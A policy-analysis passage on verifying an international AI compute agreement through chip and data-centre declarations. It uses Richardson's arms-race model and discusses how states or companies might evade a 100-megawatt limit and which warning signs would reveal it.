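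Counting chips could help stabilize the arms race, even though it doesn't measure the efficiency of each side's methods. Suppose the two countries in Richardson's model, with restraint terms of 0.4 and reaction terms of 0.2, each overestimate the other's chips by a factor of 1.5 and the efficiency of its methods by a factor of 1.6. Each then reacts as though the other were 2.4 times as strong as it is, so the reaction terms rise to 0.48 and the race grows without limit. Accurate declarations remove the error about chips, which lowers the reaction terms to 0.32, and the race settles at 125 units each. But counting chips would not slow companies that were building for commercial reasons. And if both governments believed the race had a finish line, learning from an accurate count that they were nearly level might tempt them to cut corners.

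The agreement could fail without anyone breaking its terms. A developer could split a training run across several 90-megawatt sites or rent chips in a third country, so the rules would have to cover those who use the compute as well as those who host it. Better methods would also let developers do more while staying under the 100-megawatt limit. Lowering the limit to compensate would cover many more sites and might require more inspections than either side would accept.

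Outright cheating would be riskier but might succeed for long enough. If intelligence agencies had a 30% chance each year of finding a hidden site, the site would have about an even chance of staying secret for two years. The list also couldn't be taken back, so if the agreement collapsed in a crisis, each side would still have the coordinates of the other's sites when it had the most reason to use them.

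Several signs would suggest trouble before that point. One country might import or manufacture many more chips than its declared sites contained, or a cluster of sites might appear just below the limit. A company might release a model much better than its declared compute seemed to allow, though good research could also explain that. It would be more worrying if a country held military exercises against targets resembling the listed data centres, or if a government kept admitting inspectors to its old sites while its leading researchers moved elsewhere.
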